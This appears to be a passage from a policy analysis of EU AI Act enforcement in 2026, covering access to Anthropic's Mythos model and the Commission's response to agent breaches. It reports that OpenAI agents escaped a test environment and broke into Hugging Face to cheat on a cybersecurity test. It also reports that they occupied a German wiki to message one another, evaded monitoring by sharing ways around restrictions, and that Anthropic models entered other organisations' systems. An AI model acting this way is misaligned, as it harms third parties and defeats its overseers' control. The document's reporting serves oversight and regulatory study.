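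The full Parliament discussed the subject again on 19 May. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*, Markéta Gregorová, a Czech member of the Greens/EFA group, wanted the EU to use its market and regulatory power to get access to Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible". Commissioner Virkkunen agreed that the new models made sophisticated attacks much easier, but said existing laws, including the AI Act, already provided the necessary tools. She promised a list of further actions within weeks.

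Sioli and Virkkunen were right about the law, but the Commission could not use those tools for another two and a half months. The strongest tool, restricting Mythos in Europe, was also poorly suited to the danger MEPs had described, because an attacker elsewhere could still use the model against a European hospital.

Most of the demands that Agence Europe reported were for better cyber defences and European alternatives to American models. None were about what the Office had received on Mythos or whether it had enough staff to check it. Five MEPs had raised the staffing question in a letter the day before the plenary debate.

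The US government could also decide who got access. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had temporarily restricted OpenAI and Anthropic to keep American adversaries from using their technology. By early August the White House was asserting control over who could use the most advanced models, according to The Next Web. Any offer of access from Anthropic to a European body therefore depended on Washington allowing it. If the Commission demanded access under Article 92 and the US government forbade it, the company would have to choose between paying an EU fine and breaking an American order.

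The main problem in the Mythos case was access, and more staff would probably not have solved it. The UK's AI Security Institute has far more technical staff than the AI Office, yet Anthropic later released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access beforehand. On the European side, the main cause was that the Commission's powers had not yet taken effect. The Commission can now fine a company that refuses access to a model on the EU market, but it has much less leverage if the company keeps the model out of Europe.

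### From the breaches to a possible investigation

The second case developed over eight months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring | OpenAI agents take over a disused German wiki; according to outside researchers, they also target the software registry RubyGems in May |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
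| By 31 July | Anthropic discloses that its models entered three other organisations' systems |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| By 13 August | Brando Benifei complains about how the EU learned of the OpenAI incident |
| 7 September | The Commission says it has an incident report from OpenAI |
| 18 September | Euractiv reports that OpenAI filed no report on RubyGems |
| By mid-October | The Office finds the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sends formal requests |
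| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations could open in December or January |

Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models and datasets, detected the intruder but did not know whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the intruder was a group of its models. The models broke in to cheat on a cybersecurity test and stole no customer data, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026).

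Anthropic then reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs and found six problematic runs in three incidents, the earliest in April, according to the most detailed account, an article on an anonymous website titled *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. On 31 July, senior Commission officials responded that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

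### How the Office found out

Benifei, an Italian MEP who helped lead the Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. He reportedly called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The complaint may be only partly fair. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI also disclosed the incident to the AI Office. Both accounts can be true if the notice arrived with the blog post or after it, or if the Office received it earlier and did not tell Parliament.

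Even a prompt report would have had to wait until OpenAI noticed the problem. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* summarises a talk that two OpenAI employees gave on 5 August. By this account, the company's monitoring failed to catch the agents sharing ways around their restrictions, and an unrelated outage revealed it about two months later. Such a delay does not breach any reporting deadline in the Code.

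Outsiders also had to uncover two other incidents. Researchers found that OpenAI agents had occupied the German wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership knew about this weeks before the company said anything publicly.

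On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that an incident report had arrived but would not say when. "Incident reports are not just a tick-box," he said, adding that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* contradicts this account, listing the wiki incident among those OpenAI did not report. Regnier may have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face, or OpenAI may have reported the wiki incident only after the story came out.

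Independent researchers published their findings on the RubyGems case on 11 September. A week later, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the RubyGems registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

The law is partly to blame for these gaps. Article 55 requires companies to report "serious" incidents but does not make clear how serious an incident must be. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting the duty narrowly. The Next Web noted that nothing was stolen in the wiki case, so it was not clear that any of the Code's deadlines for specific kinds of harm applied. But agents that ignore their instructions for two months are a warning about loss of control, and a reviewer would want to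 know about them even if they caused no damage.

### From voluntary documents to formal requests

Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and then sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report. This is one of the best public signs that somebody at the Office reads what companies send, but it is modest evidence because the gaps may have been obvious.

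The general questions that the Office had sent to more than 30 companies in August already touched on the problem. Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that they covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were more specific. According to a report that Uuk summarised in November, the Commission asked:

- how many incidents there had been, and where they affected the EU;
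- how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices;
- whether new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

These are useful questions. To count its incidents, a company may need to search old test records, as Anthropic did in July. The answer to the second question also shows whether a company has drawn any conclusions from its incidents. If an incident reveals a weakness in a company's containment, the company should change its Framework, and the Office can compare the answer with the Framework's next version.

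The requests came slowly. Euronews reported them twelve weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and ten weeks after the Commission gained its powers. Staffing may explain some of the delay, since the same small unit had to deal with replies from dozens of other companies. But the workload estimate for one provider's request is only about 80 hours, and even a unit of 36 people could have found that time for the most serious incidents of the year. The Office seems to have chosen to try cooperation first.

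In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reported that it was also preparing formal investigations of both companies. Opening an investigation would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

### Does the AI Act cover tests before release?

The Next Web reports that, according to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it never released. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to what happens in such a test.

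Küsters concludes that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules for two reasons. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55(1)(c), which contains the duty to report, applies to providers of models already on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out research models, supports this reading.

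The exclusion has a good practical reason. The most revealing safety tests give an unreleased model the chance to do something dangerous in a closed environment. If every test that went wrong could lead to a fine, companies might run fewer tests or keep worse records.

The argument for applying the Act is strongest where a released model was involved. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the Hugging Face breach along with the more capable unreleased model, according to International Security Journal's *OpenAI and Hugging Face detail AI-driven security incident*. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, points out that Sol was available in Europe, so OpenAI already had to secure it and report serious incidents. Article 2(8) excludes tests done before a model goes on the market, but Sol was already on the market. Under the Code, a model's indirect involvement is enough to start the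 reporting deadlines.

The Commission can also rely on Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would mean little if the duty could never cover what a company did before release. Bloomberg's sources suggested a similar reading when they said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But the duty may apply only once the model is on the market, even if it then requires the provider to look back at how it developed the model.

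A weaker third argument is that the agents reached real companies' systems, and Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of AI systems outside a laboratory, but OpenAI had not planned for its models to leave the test environment.

Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This seems right. Because Sol was involved, the Commission has a fairly strong case that OpenAI had to report the breach. If the next incident involves only unreleased models, the Commission will have to rely mainly on the word "development". Anthropic's incidents reportedly involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. If any of these was on the EU market at the time, the Commission could use the same argument as for Sol.

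The companies have two other possible defences. The Hugging Face and Anthropic breaches happened during the good-faith year that the Commission had promised signatories, and judges might hesitate to uphold a large fine for conduct in that period. The companies could also argue that the incidents had too little effect on the EU to count as systemic risk, which the Act defines partly by its effect on the EU market. That may be why the Commission asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

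### Which documents the Office can demand

Article 91 covers only information that the Commission needs to assess compliance, so a company could refuse to hand over records of an activity it considers outside the AI Act. It would risk a fine if it was wrong. The table shows what each reading would probably mean for the Hugging Face case.

| Document | If the Act covers tests before release | If it covers only released models |
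|---|---|---|
| Updated Model Report for Sol | Yes | Yes |
| Records of Sol's actions during the test | Yes | Probably |
| Description of the test environment | Yes | Probably, because Sol ran in it |
| Records of the unreleased model's actions | Yes | Only where they help to explain what Sol did |
| Risk assessment before the test | Yes | Only the parts about Sol |
| Records of tests with unreleased models alone | Yes | Probably not |

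The Office can use the first row to avoid much of the dispute. Under the Code, a breach like this can require an updated Model Report. The Office can ask OpenAI why its justification for selling Sol still holds after the breach, and to answer well, OpenAI would have to explain what happened in the test. The Office can also ask about the Framework, which has to cover the company's lighter tests during development.

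The last row is the most worrying. A company usually tests its most capable model before anyone outside can use it, so the Office could have its weakest rights to evidence when a model is newest and the company understands it least. The Office gets a Model Report if the company later releases the model, but it may never receive any documents if the company keeps the model for research.

Reviewers may also be unable to read all the documents they receive. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a single weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Reviewing 20,000 actions at one minute each would take 333 hours, or more than 14 weeks of one reviewer's productive time. Reviewers would need software to sort the records and enough technical knowledge to decide what it should look for.

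Küsters proposes that the Commission use the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism to clarify how companies should report serious incidents that occur in tests before release. He compares this to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. Guidance would be quickest, but it cannot extend the Act beyond its wording. A new commitment in the Code could go further, though it would bind only companies that agreed to it. Neither option would supply the investigators, and a unit of about 40 people would struggle to provide them while also reading Model Reports.

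### Political pressure on enforcement

The Commission had reasons to be cautious, since a heavy fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could have made two sets of talks harder. In the spring and summer, the Commission was negotiating with American companies for access to their best cybersecurity models. It also wanted the US government to join a global agreement on AI. According to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarised, Brussels had failed to win over Donald Trump and renewed its efforts after the November midterm elections, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress.

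Others pushed for stronger enforcement. Three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders with two MEPs and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with the full range of measures, from testing models to imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, such as those about test results.

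The evidence that politics slowed the two cases is circumstantial. Bloomberg's report of possible investigations came about a month after the midterms, which could suggest that the Commission had waited for a better moment. But the companies had replied to the October requests by then, which could also explain the timing. Before the elections, in a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen also repeated that the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the AI Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

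Legal doubt explains the delay at least as well. If the Commission fined a company over a research model and the Court of Justice then ruled that the Act did not cover the test, every other developer would know it could withhold similar records. The Commission could reduce that risk by basing its first case on GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's duty to report the breach, and leaving the wider question of unreleased models for later.
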